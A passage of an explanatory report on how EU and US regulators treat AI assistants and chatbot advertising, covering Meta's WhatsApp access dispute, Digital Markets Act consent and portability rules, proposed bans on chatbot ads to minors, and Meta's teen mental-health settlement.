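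In December 2025 the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose a temporary measure to keep rivals on WhatsApp. These steps were meant to prevent lasting harm during the investigations. Neither authority had by then made a final decision on whether Meta had broken the law.

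ChatGPT gained most of its users without WhatsApp, which supports part of Meta's defence. A small, little-known developer may need access to WhatsApp more. But an order requiring Meta to give rivals access would help such a developer little if Meta could charge a high price per message. If Meta had to provide access for free, it would bear some of its competitors' costs, and OpenAI would benefit along with the newcomers.

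### Personal data under European law

The Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on very large technology companies, including Google and Meta, for services the European Commission has designated, such as Google Search, YouTube and Instagram. A company needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from a designated service with data from its other services.

Whether the rule applies to an assistant therefore depends on where the data comes from. Google needs consent to combine someone's YouTube history with their Gemini data. The Commission did not designate Gmail in 2023, so the rule would cover a transfer from Gmail to Gemini only if the Commission had since designated one of them. General European privacy law applies in either case.

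A consent rule may have little effect on personalized answers, because Google already asks people before it connects their data to Gemini, and those who want the feature will agree. The rule matters more for ads, because people gain less from agreeing to personalized ads. Meta excluded the European Union when it began using AI chats to personalize ads, which suggests that European law can weaken the link between conversations and ad revenue.

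The Act also gives people the right to have a designated service send the data they have supplied or generated to another company at their request, continuously and free of charge. Someone could use this right to give a new assistant their search history, without waiting for it to learn the same things. But a person could also hand ten years of searches to a careless or dishonest company by approving one request. Strict checks on the recipient would reduce that risk, though a large company could pass them more easily than a start-up.

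Meta's dispute with the Commission shows how hard it is to define a free choice. In November 2023 Meta asked European users of Facebook and Instagram to choose between paying for an ad-free version and accepting ads based on their combined data. The Commission ruled in April 2025 that Meta should also have offered them an equivalent version that used less of their data, and fined the company €200 million, roughly eight hours of its revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace.

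Meta added a free version with less personalized ads in November 2024. In December 2025 the Commission said Meta would let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for personalized ads and sharing less of it. Less personalized ads protect privacy but may not make the service more enjoyable. In the Facebook experiment described earlier, people spent less time on the site when its ads were less relevant.

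### Chatbot ads for minors

US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards in 2026 and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act. According to Ji and colleagues, the bill would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

Such a ban would mainly make OpenAI's existing promise about minors legally binding, with less effect on ChatGPT's revenue. Its effect on Google could depend on whether the law treated AI Mode as a chatbot or a search engine.

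A ban for minors also requires a company to know which users are minors. It can ask for identity documents, which exposes adults' data too, or estimate age from what people write, which means analysing their conversations more closely. Either method costs money. An age-checking system that cost $5 million a year would cost half a cent per user for a company with a billion users and $5 per user for one with a million.

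Losing the ad revenue could also lead companies to offer minors a weaker free service, which is why a moderate limit on ads can work better than a ban in the model by Ji and colleagues. But the main reason to protect children separately is that they are easier to persuade, and the model doesn't account for this.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, began a study of young people's use of chatbots as companions. It ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement, use personal data from conversations and test for harm to children. The orders were not accusations of breaking the law, but the answers could still be valuable because the agency can demand internal test results that outside researchers never see.

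### What engagement cost Meta

In August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over the effects of its social media apps on teenagers' mental health, Veiga reported. It agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts.

In the third quarter, Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement, which reduced its earnings per share from $7.40 to $3.83. The full $18 billion equals about 26 days of revenue at that quarter's pace, or ten weeks of operating profit before the charge.

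Whether that is enough to change a company's behaviour depends on how much it earns from the design in question. If features that kept teenagers online raised Meta's total revenue by 1%, or $2.6 billion a year, the settlement would cancel out about seven years of that gain. If Meta had seen only a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the expected cost would have been $4.5 billion, which the extra revenue would have covered in less than two years.

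The settlement amount doesn't measure the harm, because companies settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial, and states may accept less than they think they could win. The new duties could have side effects, since Meta has to learn more about its users' ages to enforce them.

The case concerned social media, so it doesn't establish what liability a company would face for an assistant that held teenagers' attention. But it gives Meta and its rivals a reason to keep records of how they tested features that hold attention, and their lawyers a reason to ask what those tests found.
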